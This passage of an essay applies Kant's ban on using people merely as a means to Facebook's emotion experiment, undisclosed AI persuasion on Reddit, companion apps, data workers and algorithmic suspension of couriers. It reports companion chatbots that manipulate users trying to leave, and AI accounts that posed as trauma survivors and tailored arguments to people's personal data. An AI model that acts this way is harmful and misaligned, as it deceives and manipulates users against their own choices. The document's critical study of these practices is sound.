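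An opt-out is weaker than consent, though. It treats silence as agreement, and authors who do not know that a company has copied their work cannot opt out. It comes close to consent only if the company tells people before it uses their data and they can refuse without being penalised. An opt-out may also come too late if a model has already been trained on the data. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, calls for consent that is "ongoing, meaningful, and revocable", but lists the difficulty of getting data back out of trained models among the main objections to his own proposal.

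### Consent through terms of service

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed which friends' posts 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, without telling them. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out of the feed on any viewing, although it stayed on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

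When users saw fewer positive posts, they wrote about one fewer positive word and about 0.4 more negative words per thousand. When they saw fewer negative posts, the opposite happened. The effects were tiny, but Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) calculated that at Facebook's scale they would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

Facebook almost certainly used these people, because it wanted to measure their reactions. It fails the test because they did not give genuine consent in Kleingeld's sense. According to the paper, all users accept Facebook's Data Use Policy when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research." But someone who opened an account in 2009 could not have learned from any policy that Facebook would hide her friends' good news to see whether she became gloomier. The policy did not mention research at the time. The journalist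 Kashmir Hill discovered that Facebook added the word four months after the experiment, according to the blog How Did We Get Into This Mess? (2014).

In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. He explained that nobody had insisted on either because the Common Rule, the main American rules on research with human subjects, did not bind Facebook, a private company. Cornell's review board had also decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

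Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused. *Facebook researcher apologizes for toying with users' emotions* (Lorenzetti, 2014) reports that he conceded the benefits of the research may not have justified that anxiety. He also said the company did the research because it cared about the emotional effect of its product and was concerned that friends' negativity might drive people away from the site. The second reason is commercial, which does not make it a bad one, but users could hardly have guessed it.

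Others defended the experiment more firmly, arguing that Facebook already filtered every user's feed. According to The New York Times, it chose about 300 items for each visit from about 1,500 at the time. Meyer (2015) calls the public's reaction the "A/B illusion". People object when a company tries A on some users and B on others, but not when it imposes A on everyone without testing its effects. She argues that an experiment without consent is sometimes the more ethical choice.

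Meyer is right that an untested change can do more harm than a test. If Facebook had permanently filled its feed with cheerful posts, few people would have complained, and nobody would have known the effect. But untested changes need a justification, and so do experiments. Users who accept that Facebook must choose 300 posts have agreed to a selection meant to interest them. In the experiment, Facebook selected posts to find out whether it could alter what users wrote.

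A person can wrong someone without harming them, so the small size of the effect does not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a salesman who threatens to reveal that a colleague is a lesbian unless she gives him some sales leads. Everyone already knows this, and she thinks he is joking. She gives him the leads, which he was entitled to anyway. Some philosophers think he still uses her merely as a means. Others think he only shows a bad attitude, and they could say the same of Facebook.

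### Undisclosed AI on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts to see whether they would change people's minds. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers reviewed the replies before posting them. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and its members learned of the experiment only in April 2025, when the moderators told them.

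Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Notebookcheck reported that the bots also had access to the gender, age, location, ethnicity and political orientation of the person they were answering, all inferred from that person's earlier posts. This is a clear case of using data to act on the person it describes.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), begins with the danger that malicious people might use AI to manipulate public opinion. The results suggested that the danger was real. The AI's posts were three to six times more persuasive than humans' posts, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. After the protests, the team decided not to publish.

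The agreement fails here because members were deceived, and the case is close to Kant's false promise. They had agreed to let other people try to change their minds, but the researchers were doing something else. The moderators wrote that they would have refused if the researchers had asked beforehand.

The researchers replied that the lack of comparable field experiments left an "unacceptable gap" in knowledge, that the benefits outweighed the risks, and that they had ethics approval. But the university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*) that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, though its recommendations were not legally binding. According to the moderators, the committee had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without approval.

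Kant's ban excludes the appeal to benefits, though a defender of Parfit's rational consent reading would take it seriously. A more interesting defence is that members come to this forum to have their views changed, so they share that end with whoever argues with them. Some of them would surely also be glad to help expose manipulative AI. This defence fails because members come looking for good reasons to change their minds, and the false identities gave them bad ones. For example, someone who changes her mind about abuse because a survivor has described it to her is relying on that testimony, and in this case the survivor was invented.

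The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum to study how persuasive its models were. It did this "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects," they told Retraction Watch in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). OpenAI's agreement to use the content was with Reddit, not with the people who wrote the posts. Even so, the moderators evidently thought copying members' words was much less serious than deceiving the members. This fits the view that using a person's text is not always using the person, or is at least a much milder use.

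Not all of the experiment's critics wanted such research to stop. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical but defended experiments that researchers conduct openly.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Consent can be spoiled without deception. Companion apps offer AI characters that act as friends or romantic partners, and users know that they are talking to software. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chat records, users said some kind of farewell in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations, and more often in long ones.

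In an audit, researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps. To simulate each user, they had the AI model GPT-4o write four messages as a human might, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. They classed some as hints that the user was leaving too soon, some as claims that the character would suffer, and some as descriptions of the character physically holding the user back.

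| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 per cent. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they do not seem to depend on a long relationship.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, whom they randomly assigned to six groups. Each person chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and was then told to say goodbye. People who got a neutral goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one. Many people stayed out of curiosity and some wrote back because they were angry at the bot, but they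 did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Of 250 people who replied to a manipulative message, about three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

The participants in this experiment were paid to chat and told when to say goodbye, so it shows little about what happens after months of daily conversation. They had agreed to take part in a study, but not to this treatment. One participant wrote on Reddit that the bot reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left her.

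The apps use their users to make money through subscriptions, purchases or advertising. The users agreed to chat, but a goodbye withdraws that agreement, at least for the day. On O'Neill's account, a refusal has to be able to stop the use, and here the app responds by trying to get round it. The message need not be false, since its promise of one more thing may be true, but it works by making people curious rather than by giving them a reason to stay.

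A defender could say that some users want this. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, compares the apps to the Tamagotchi, a toy pet that demands attention, and people who bought one wanted it to be demanding. Someone who chooses to talk to a jealous vampire may enjoy hearing that he will not let her go. The defence is reasonable for characters that users choose for this kind of drama, and some of the replies the researchers counted may have been in character, since they picked popular characters at random on three of the apps. But the defence does not justify such replies from a companion that a company advertises as caring. Users who enjoyed the drama would also presumably have stayed because they were enjoying it, and the experiment did not find this.

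Character.ai told WIRED, in *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*, that it had not reviewed the study and so could not comment. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not reply. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the messages came from developers' instructions or from training, and whether designers knew how common they were. In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), De Freitas said that companies might not know of the specific tactics, but do know that they often optimise for engagement. A company that had never looked might at first have been guilty only of indifference, but it is harder to claim ignorance now that De Freitas and colleagues have published the percentages.

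Fear of bad publicity probably won't stop companies from manipulating users. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app. Needy and controlling replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "One more thing" reply did not, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. It was the most effective tactic and also one of the safest for the company, so a firm that is honest only when honesty is profitable has no reason to give it up. Some laws now restrict manipulative design whether or not it is profitable.

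### An unannounced experiment on prices

Suppose the courier company wants to know how much it can charge for delivery. For four weeks its system adds $2 to the fee of 10,000 customers, picked at random, and leaves the fee of another 10,000 unchanged. The company tells neither group about the test. Each customer sees the correct total before paying.

The company uses all 20,000 customers because it needs their reactions. It uses those who pay the normal fee as a comparison, and it also uses those who see the higher fee and decide to cook. In an ordinary sale, a customer who dislikes the price can refuse, and the seller gets nothing from her. Here her refusal is the information the company wants, so she is still part of the experiment when she declines the meal.

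Customers who pay have agreed to the price but not to the test. The terms of service may say that "fees may vary", but that is no better than Facebook's Data Use Policy, because it does not disclose what the company is trying to find out or what the test may cost them. Korsgaard's question is whether a scheme would still work if everyone knew about it and could stop it. This one would not, because some customers in the higher-priced group would order from a friend's phone to get the lower price.

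Meyer's argument has some force here. The company could have raised everyone's fee by $2 on a hunch, and customers would have complained but paid. It seems odd that charging only half of them the extra $2 should be worse. Shopkeepers also try out prices all the time. If a greengrocer raises the price of apples on Tuesday to see what happens, nobody thinks he has wronged his customers, who more or less expect it.

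These points show that the case is mild. Under a strict consent condition, the greengrocer also acts wrongly, as does a person who stands in a stranger's shade, and that counts against the condition. But the greengrocer charges everyone the same and learns only how many apples he sold. How the company uses the results matters more. If it sets one new fee for everybody, it does roughly what the greengrocer does. If it learns the most each customer will pay and then charges her that amount, it is using what she revealed against her, an end few customers could share.

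Under American research rules, according to the blog Out of the Jungle (2014), a review board can waive consent only if the research carries minimal risk, the waiver does not harm people's rights and welfare, the research could not practicably go ahead without it, and people receive further information afterwards where appropriate. A $2 test that the company later disclosed might well qualify for a waiver. But on Kleingeld's account, researchers may not go without consent merely because the risk is small.

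To pass the stricter test, the company would have to make several changes:

- Before anyone orders, it tells customers that it is testing delivery fees, what it wants to learn, and how much extra they might pay.
- It includes only customers who say yes. Everyone else pays the normal fee, and the company leaves their orders, and their decisions not to order, out of the results.
- It does not use what it learns about individual customers to set their own prices later.
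- If too few people agree, it drops the experiment or pays volunteers more. It does not go back to doing it in secret.

These changes would make the company's results less reliable. Volunteers may care less about prices than other customers do, and people behave differently when they know they are being watched. The company could instead announce that delivery will cost $2 more in one city for a month, and compare total orders there with those in a similar city. That would not strictly meet the second condition, since people who cook would still affect the total. But the company would be open about the test, charge everyone in the city the same, and learn no more about its customers than the greengrocer does.

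### Bad institutions or bad choices

Many critics think cases like these reflect a larger problem. In a post that Dazed quoted in *Facebook apologises for emotionally manipulative study*, the researcher Kate Crawford blamed the Facebook experiment on a general neglect of "ethics, power and consent on platforms." Garrido Merchán argues that an economy which treats people as raw material for predictions violates the categorical imperative through the design of its institutions rather than through individual actions. Even if no engineer intends anything wrong, people have no way to refuse.

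Yarkoni (2014), in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, starts from a similar observation but draws almost the opposite conclusion. He thinks the ethical objections to the experiment are really objections to how society regulates data and privacy, and "have nothing to do with Facebook in particular." If the fault lies in the system, it seems unfair to single out one company. But Facebook is still responsible for choosing to run this experiment on these people, even if other firms' consent forms were just as bad.

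Kant's own ban concerns what an agent does and the maxim they act on, which favours looking at particular choices. This raises a difficulty for Garrido Merchán, who says that a system of data governance respects the ban better when it contains fewer relationships that subject people to others' will without their consent. His view makes mere use a quantity to reduce, which, as Nozick remarked, is not how Kant thought of it.

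Some critics, however, think that focusing on individual choices hides too much. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2022) describes objections from feminist philosophers and philosophers of race, who argue that Kantian respect is owed to an abstract person and overlooks inequality between actual people. One of these critics, Charles Mills, wanted to repair Kant's idea rather than abandon it. The objection has some bearing on consent, because a lonely person whose only regular conversation is with a companion app can refuse the app less easily than someone with a busy social life, although both accepted the same terms.

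The studies give some support to each view. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators, and the ethics committee had already recommended changes, so the team's conduct was a choice. The evidence from the companion apps is less clear. Flourish produced no manipulative replies, so a company can build such an app without them. But Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal form commits it to a social purpose, and unlike the other five it sold no premium add-ons at the time of the audit. With only one app of this kind, nobody can tell whether its designers made better choices or whether its business gave them less reason to make bad ones.

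## Applying the test to workers

The courier company's customers did not know how it was using them in the secret price test, whereas its couriers know that they work for it and have agreed to do so. On most consent accounts, this agreement, if genuine, goes a long way towards showing that the company does not use them merely as a means. But Kant also tells people not to make themselves mere means for others, a warning that *Kant on Being a Useful Member of the World* (Sticker 2025) discusses. The warning would be pointless if agreeing to be used always prevented someone from being a mere means. A firm therefore has to work out what it owes its workers beyond getting their consent.

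### Bowie's Kantian firm

The American business ethicist Norman Bowie has given the most detailed Kantian account of how firms should treat their workers. Bowie (2008) notes that Edward Freeman and William Evan had already proposed a Kantian theory of what a firm owes to everyone with a stake in it. Bowie himself argues from the Formula of Humanity that a firm must not coerce or deceive its workers and must give them work that develops their rational capacities.

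Bowie also argues that workers should have a say in the rules. He relies on another of Kant's formulas, which asks people to act as members of a "kingdom of ends", a community whose members make the laws that bind them. If a firm is such a community, the people a rule affects should help make it before it takes effect, and shareholders' interests do not automatically take priority.

Having a say does little for workers who do not know how the business is doing. Bowie therefore recommends open-book management, in which a firm shows employees its financial figures and teaches them how to read them. Managers usually know far more than workers, which makes deception easy. If the courier company claimed that it could not afford higher fees, couriers who had seen the accounts could check the claim. They would also have noticed that it had never paid a 40-delivery bonus.

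Bowie lists six conditions for meaningful work in *A Kantian theory of meaningful work* (1998). The right-hand column shows how the courier company could fail to meet each one.

| Condition | How the courier company could fail it |
|---|---|
| Workers enter into the work freely | Couriers accept any terms because nobody else is hiring |
| It lets them exercise autonomy and independence | The app dictates every turn and marks down couriers who take another street |
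| It enables them to develop their rational capacities | The system makes all the decisions, and couriers never learn how |
| The wage is enough for their physical welfare | After repairs and insurance, a full week's fees do not cover food and rent |
| It supports their moral development | Couriers who mark late orders as delivered get better ratings than honest ones |
| It is not paternalistic | The company holds back part of each fee as savings, for the couriers' own good |

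Whether work is meaningful in Bowie's sense doesn't depend on whether workers enjoy it, so a courier who loves cycling may still lack meaningful work. In a later chapter, *Dignity and Meaningful Work* (2019), Bowie argues that human dignity justifies an obligation to provide such work, partly because people experience their own dignity through it.

### Whether Kant asks for this much

Much of this goes beyond what Kant wrote. In his lectures, the mason and the servant only have to agree to the work and be paid. In the preface to the *Groundwork*, he praises the division of labour because people who stick to one kind of work do it better, and he raises no concern there about how narrow work affects them.

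The conditions about rational capacities and moral development have a more serious problem. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant says that people have a duty to promote their own perfection and other people's happiness, but not other people's perfection. He thinks a duty to perfect someone else is contradictory, because a person's perfection consists in setting ends by their own idea of what duty requires, which nobody else can do for them. An employer that sets out to improve its workers' reason and morals seems to be trying to do this for them.

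Kant is also an awkward authority to cite in support of giving workers a say. As Sticker notes, he thought that people who depend on others for their living could be only passive citizens, who may not participate fully in public life. He put all women in the same class. Logos' *Kant in the 21st Century* presents him as an underappreciated theorist of labour whose insights and mistakes are both valuable.

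Bowie could keep most of his theory by weakening it. An employer cannot make its workers rational, but it can damage capacities they already have or leave them no room to use those capacities. A rule against doing that does not require the employer to take anyone else's perfection as its end. The wage condition also remains in a different form, since people who cannot live on their pay cannot afford to refuse the next bad offer. In this weaker version, a team asks what a job does to people but does not have to show that every job improves them.

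Another criticism comes from *The ILO's Labour Standards for the Protection of Employee Rights*, which compares Bowie's theory with the standards of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. It concludes that a Kantian theory can on the whole justify these standards, but has difficulty with trade unions, child protection and non-discrimination. The difficulty with unions is perhaps unsurprising, since the theory begins with what each person can agree to, and couriers who bargain separately have little bargaining power. The article also suggests refining Bowie's account of freedom with that of the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it.

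### People managed by software

Pettit's idea fits algorithmic management well, because a courier whose account the company can switch off is in its power even when it treats them well. In Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had taken unsafe rides because they feared that refusing would lower their ratings and might make them lose their accounts. In the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those turned out to have done nothing wrong, which is about one in seven of everyone who answered. People with a grievance may be more likely to respond, so the true share could well be lower.

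Simet and Bacciarelli describe a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, which the charity Médecins du Monde published in 2026. After expenses, the workers earned less than €4 an hour, about a third of the French minimum wage. More than half had gone a whole day without a proper meal in the past year because they could not afford one. Most delivery platforms in France treat their workers as self-employed, so the minimum wage does not apply to them.

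These findings mean that consent has to be judged for each offer, not only for the terms of service. A courier accepts the terms once but receives dozens of offers a day. She agrees freely to an offer only if declining it would lose her nothing but the fee. The courier company could easily ensure this by leaving declined offers out of couriers' records and telling them so. It would then have to pay more for trips that couriers don't want, which is presumably why a company might prefer to keep the effect of refusals vague.

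Whether couriers can leave altogether depends partly on the welfare system. Sticker argues that people who must accept any job or lose benefits are poorly placed to resist being treated as mere means. He favours an unconditional basic income for everyone, because people could then leave exploitative jobs and still be useful to others on their own terms. A firm cannot introduce a basic income, but it can avoid designing its terms to take advantage of workers' lack of one.

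### People who label data and moderate content

AI systems depend on people their users never meet. Some write, label or grade the examples that models learn from. Others review violent and abusive material so that a model or website can filter it out.

In an investigation on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, journalists systematically recorded the public job postings of Mindrift, a firm that recruits freelancers for this work, from 16 March to 19 July 2025 and spoke to its workers. The postings invited people to "help shape the future of AI" and be paid for their expertise, but many left out that work was not guaranteed. Many workers said they had waited weeks or months for a task after joining. Mindrift pays for each task completed accurately, so workers earn nothing while they wait. The postings are good evidence of what the firm told applicants, but the length of the waits is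 less certain because it rests on workers' accounts.

An advertisement that never mentions hours makes no false promise about them. But a firm benefits from having trained people ready whenever a client turns up, and those people bear the burden of waiting. On Kleingeld's account, workers genuinely consent only if they know how they will serve the firm's end and what burdens that involves. A firm could meet this requirement by telling applicants how many paid hours its recent recruits received in their first three months.

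*Human Labor Behind AI*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, describes a shift from simple, badly paid "ghost work" to work by specialists whose judgement AI companies need for evaluation and safety. A lawyer who grades a model's legal answers uses her reason far more than someone who draws boxes around pedestrians in images, so her job better meets one of Bowie's conditions. It may not meet the others any better if she also waits weeks for a task.

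Bowie's requirement that workers have a say is also relevant to data work. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied 52 people who commission data work on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and found a gap between their assumptions about the workers and the workers themselves. They also argue that annotators, who know a dataset best, are often left out of discussions of whether it is fair. A team that asked annotators about fairness would be treating them as people with judgement, and would probably get a better dataset.

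Content moderation raises a different problem, because the work can injure the people who do it. Ankers-Brailsford, in *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, a student policy report, calls for spending on the mental health of current and former workers, and for a global rate of pay. Kant's argument about other people's perfection does not excuse an employer here, because a firm that leaves a moderator unable to sleep or concentrate has damaged the capacities that Bowie wants employers to develop. At the least, applicants should know what they will see before they accept, and should be able to stop on a bad day without losing the job.

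AI companies often buy labelling work through contractors and may know little about the working conditions. They still use the workers under Kerstein's definition, because they intend people to do the labelling. A company can be excused for not knowing how a contractor treats its workers only if it has tried to find out.

### People whose tasks AI takes over

Suppose that until last year the courier company employed twelve dispatchers, who assigned every order by hand. The new system learned the job from records of their decisions. The company then dismissed nine dispatchers and kept three to check suspensions.

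If the company did not tell the dispatchers why it was recording their decisions, it used them without their genuine consent for an end that few of them could share. The ban on using people merely as a means hardly applies to the dismissals themselves, because a company that no longer needs people has stopped using them.

Sticker offers a way to explain what may still be wrong. In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026), he argues that Kant can explain both why it is dangerous to be treated as a mere means and why it is valuable to be a means, and that AI may expose people to that danger and deprive them of that value. The danger, which is the more familiar half of the argument, applies to workers such as data labellers. The other half depends on a duty that Kant mentions only briefly, to be "a useful member of the world."

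Sticker (2025) traces the duty to be useful to the duty to help others, since someone who helps other people is a means to their ends. Kant treats being useful as a duty to oneself, but Sticker draws on Corinna Mieth and Garrath Williams, who argue that this duty also limits what others may do. For example, a state that forbids asylum seekers to take paid work denies them the chance to be useful. A company that replaces its dispatchers might do something similar on a smaller scale.

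The comparison is limited because the state shuts asylum seekers out of all paid work, while the dispatchers can look for another job. Sticker also accepts that the duty leaves people much latitude and that useful work, such as raising children, need not be paid. Some paid work isn't useful. The anthropologist David Graeber put the share of pointless jobs at 37 to 40 per cent, while other studies that Sticker cites put it at about 5 to 8 per cent. Losing a pointless task doesn't make a person less useful, but a dispatcher who knew which courier had a bad knee and gave her the flat routes has lost something of value, even with generous severance pay.

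It therefore matters which tasks a firm hands over to AI, and workers are well placed to judge. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia and Cerquitelli (2026) asked 202 workers to rate 171 workplace tasks on a five-question scale of pointlessness based on Graeber's theory. They point out that research on whole occupations overlooks how much the tasks within one job can differ. The courier company could have asked its dispatchers to rate their tasks this way before deciding what to automate.

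Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro think the main Kantian problem is how people who use AI treat their own humanity, rather than how they use others. In 2024 they argued that students who have ChatGPT write their humanities essays violate a duty to cultivate their own humanity, meaning their capacity to set and pursue ends. Sticker objected that their idea of humanity was ambiguous, that their argument would absurdly require every student to specialise in the humanities, and that the ban on using others was a better place to start. *Using AI, Using Humanity* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2026) defends the argument against all three objections.

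The two sides disagree partly about who does wrong. For Sticker it is mainly whoever uses or excludes the worker, while for Aylsworth and Castro it is the person who lets a machine do their thinking. Aylsworth and Castro's view applies better to students, who choose how to write their essays, than to employees whose manager tells them to use AI. But it accounts for a loss that Sticker's does not. Suppose one of the remaining dispatchers is well paid, knows what the company is doing and is still useful to it, but now only approves what the system suggests. The company may not be using her merely as a means, but she may be losing the judgement that made her good at her job.

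There is some evidence for such a loss. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, published by beSpacific, describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues with 269 people and a follow-up survey of 270. Relying on AI reduced people's confidence in their own ability, their sense that the work was theirs and the meaning they found in it. Actively collaborating with AI lessened these effects. The study measured how people felt rather than whether they had become worse at thinking, so it supports Aylsworth and Castro only indirectly. On Kant's view, an employer cannot take over a worker's duty to herself, but can leave her enough of the work to fulfil that duty.

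Althorpe, in *What is Meaningful Work?*, rejects accounts based on autonomy alone and argues that meaningful work must be complex and involve the people doing it in what it contributes to society. The dispatcher's old job met both conditions, but approving the system's suggestions meets neither very well.

### Suspending a courier

Roadworks close a bridge, and for a week one courier's evening trips take ten minutes longer than planned. The company's system flags her as delivering for a rival at the same time. On Friday afternoon it suspends her and sends a message that she has broken the rules. She does not know which rule, nobody answers her emails, and she loses a weekend's income.

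Uber's drivers had similar experiences. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €825 million for automated decisions it made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), its systems could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could permanently lose their accounts. Drivers were sometimes suspected of making needless detours to raise the fare, according to a report carried by Euronext. The regulator found that Uber had neither properly informed drivers nor provided adequate human review. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

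The courier company can be using its courier merely as a means even after suspending her, because it uses the threat of suspension to control her and every other courier. She accepted terms that let the company suspend accounts, but she could not have agreed to a rule that nobody had told her about. Even if the ban did not apply, the company would be failing to treat her as an end, because she can give reasons and respond to them, yet nobody has asked for her explanation, which is a good one.

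Suppose one of the three remaining dispatchers reviews every suspension before it takes effect. Little will change if she sees only a fraud score and a button and has 40 seconds for each case. But if she can look at the route, ask the courier what happened and overrule the system, the courier will keep her weekend's income. The Texas survey suggests that such a reviewer would find many mistakes.

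A capable AI model could also catch mistakes by reading the courier's explanation and checking it against a list of roadworks. But a human reviewer can be held responsible, and the courier can demand that she justify her decision. Careful review does not help, though, if the rule itself is bad. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut workers' access to shifts when they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A human who applied that rule conscientiously would have penalised the same people. Under most Kantian accounts, the test applies to the policy and the reasons for it, whoever carries it out.

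Article 10 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account. The people who oversee automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them. Article 11 entitles workers to written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect. They can also ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

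The directive is stricter than a Kantian test in one respect. If a customer reports at two in the morning that a courier has threatened her, a Kantian could accept an automatic suspension until a person can review the report, especially if the company pays the courier for lost work when a report proves false. Article 10 does not allow an automatic suspension even in this case.

In other respects the directive requires less than Bowie does. Bowie would have workers help to make the rules. Under the directive, platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them and consult their representatives before changing those systems, but a company can hear objections and go ahead anyway. The directive also does not require companies to open their books to workers, though it bans some practices outright, such as processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

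Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). A directive binds governments, so couriers in most of the Union cannot yet rely on it against a private company. They have the General Data Protection Regulation, under which the Dutch regulator fined Uber and which already restricts significant decisions that software makes alone.

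Neither law deals much with the reviewer, who is also a worker. If the company allows her 40 seconds a case, it treats the couriers unfairly and leaves her with passive work, which Lee and colleagues found people experience as less meaningful. Giving her the time and authority to disagree with the system would be better for her and the couriers.

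## Testing a project's policy by asking whether everyone could follow it

Even a careful reviewer can only apply the courier company's rules as they stand, but a team can use Kant's Formula of Universal Law to judge the rules themselves. The team writes down its policy, imagines that everyone follows it, and looks for a contradiction. One of the questions in IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for raising ethical concerns during design, takes its wording from the formula.

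The company's pay system is a good case for this test. For each order, the system uses the offers a courier has refused and how long she has been waiting to predict the lowest amount she will accept, then offers her that amount. One courier gets $4 for a trip, while a colleague who turns down more offers gets $6 for the same trip. The company does not tell either of them how it calculates the amount.

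### Writing down the maxim

Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's procedure, the team first states a maxim that includes an act, its circumstances and its purpose. The company's maxim might be: "When we need couriers, we will secretly offer each one the lowest pay we predict they will accept, to spend as little as possible on deliveries."

"Secretly" belongs in the maxim if the managers keep the method quiet because they expect to pay more once couriers know. If they would be just as happy to publish it, the word should be left out. The maxim should also state the purpose. Korsgaard (1985) argues in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that the formula tests whether a reason for acting is good enough, so the maxim has to include the reason. Kleingeld (2023) replies in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation* that Kant's own examples often leave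 the purpose out, as in the maxim of letting no insult go unavenged. Still, a team loses nothing by including the purpose.

### What counts as a contradiction

Philosophers say a policy involves a contradiction in conception if it could not work once everyone followed it, and a contradiction in the will if it could work but nobody could rationally want everyone to follow it. They disagree about what "contradiction" means here.

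On the logical reading, the imagined world is impossible because Kant's borrower would be making a kind of promise that nobody there can make. Hegel objected to such arguments, saying that a world can lack a practice, such as leaving money on deposit, without contradiction. Korsgaard answers that the contradiction is between that world and the person's plan, which needs the practice to exist.

She prefers a practical reading, on which the borrower defeats his own purpose. He wants to get money by making a false promise, but he also wills a world in which false promises get no money. The test therefore identifies actions that work only because they are exceptions. The logical and practical readings agree about false promises but not about violence.

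Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, points out that Kant's formula requires a person to will a maxim and "simultaneously" will it as a law, and that most restatements omit this word. She finds the contradiction between willing the maxim and willing it as a law. In her simplest example, I cannot will that I eat chocolate and also will that nobody does. Timmermann (2018), in *A tale of two conflicts*, agrees that the word matters but replies that the person must be understood as part of the imagined world, so the test still takes place within that world.

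In 2023 Kleingeld added a second form of the contradiction to cover policies such as never helping anyone. A rational person wills the means to their ends, including ends they may adopt later, and cannot predict what help those ends will require. So they cannot also will a world in which nobody helps.

### Running the test on the secret offers

"Everyone" here means every business that pays people by the job. Kleingeld notes that Kant also assumes the law is public knowledge, so every courier in the imagined world knows that each offer is the least the firm thinks she will take.

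On the logical reading, the maxim fails because the company cannot keep secret what everyone knows. This result may seem to depend on how the maxim is worded. A false promise works only if the lender believes it, but a courier can accept $4 without believing anything about it. So it matters whether the company would still get its cheap deliveries if everyone followed the maxim, which is the test on the practical reading.

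A delivery platform that offers each courier the least it predicts she will accept would still get some of its savings if every platform did the same. Today a courier may take $4 because she assumes that is what the trip pays. In the imagined world, she cannot tell from an offer what a trip pays, and she knows that each offer she accepts may lower the next. She has good reason to refuse early offers, so the system could no longer infer from her refusals what she would really accept. But a courier who needs tonight's money for the rent cannot hold out, and the system would still be right that she will accept a low offer. The practical contradiction therefore affects the savings that come from couriers' ignorance but not those that come from their need.

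Kleingeld counts only what follows necessarily and immediately from the maxim, not what people would probably do over time, so the loss of secrecy would count but couriers learning to bluff would not. On her reading, the company wills to keep its method secret and also wills a world in which nobody can. The policy therefore fails, provided that secrecy is part of the maxim.

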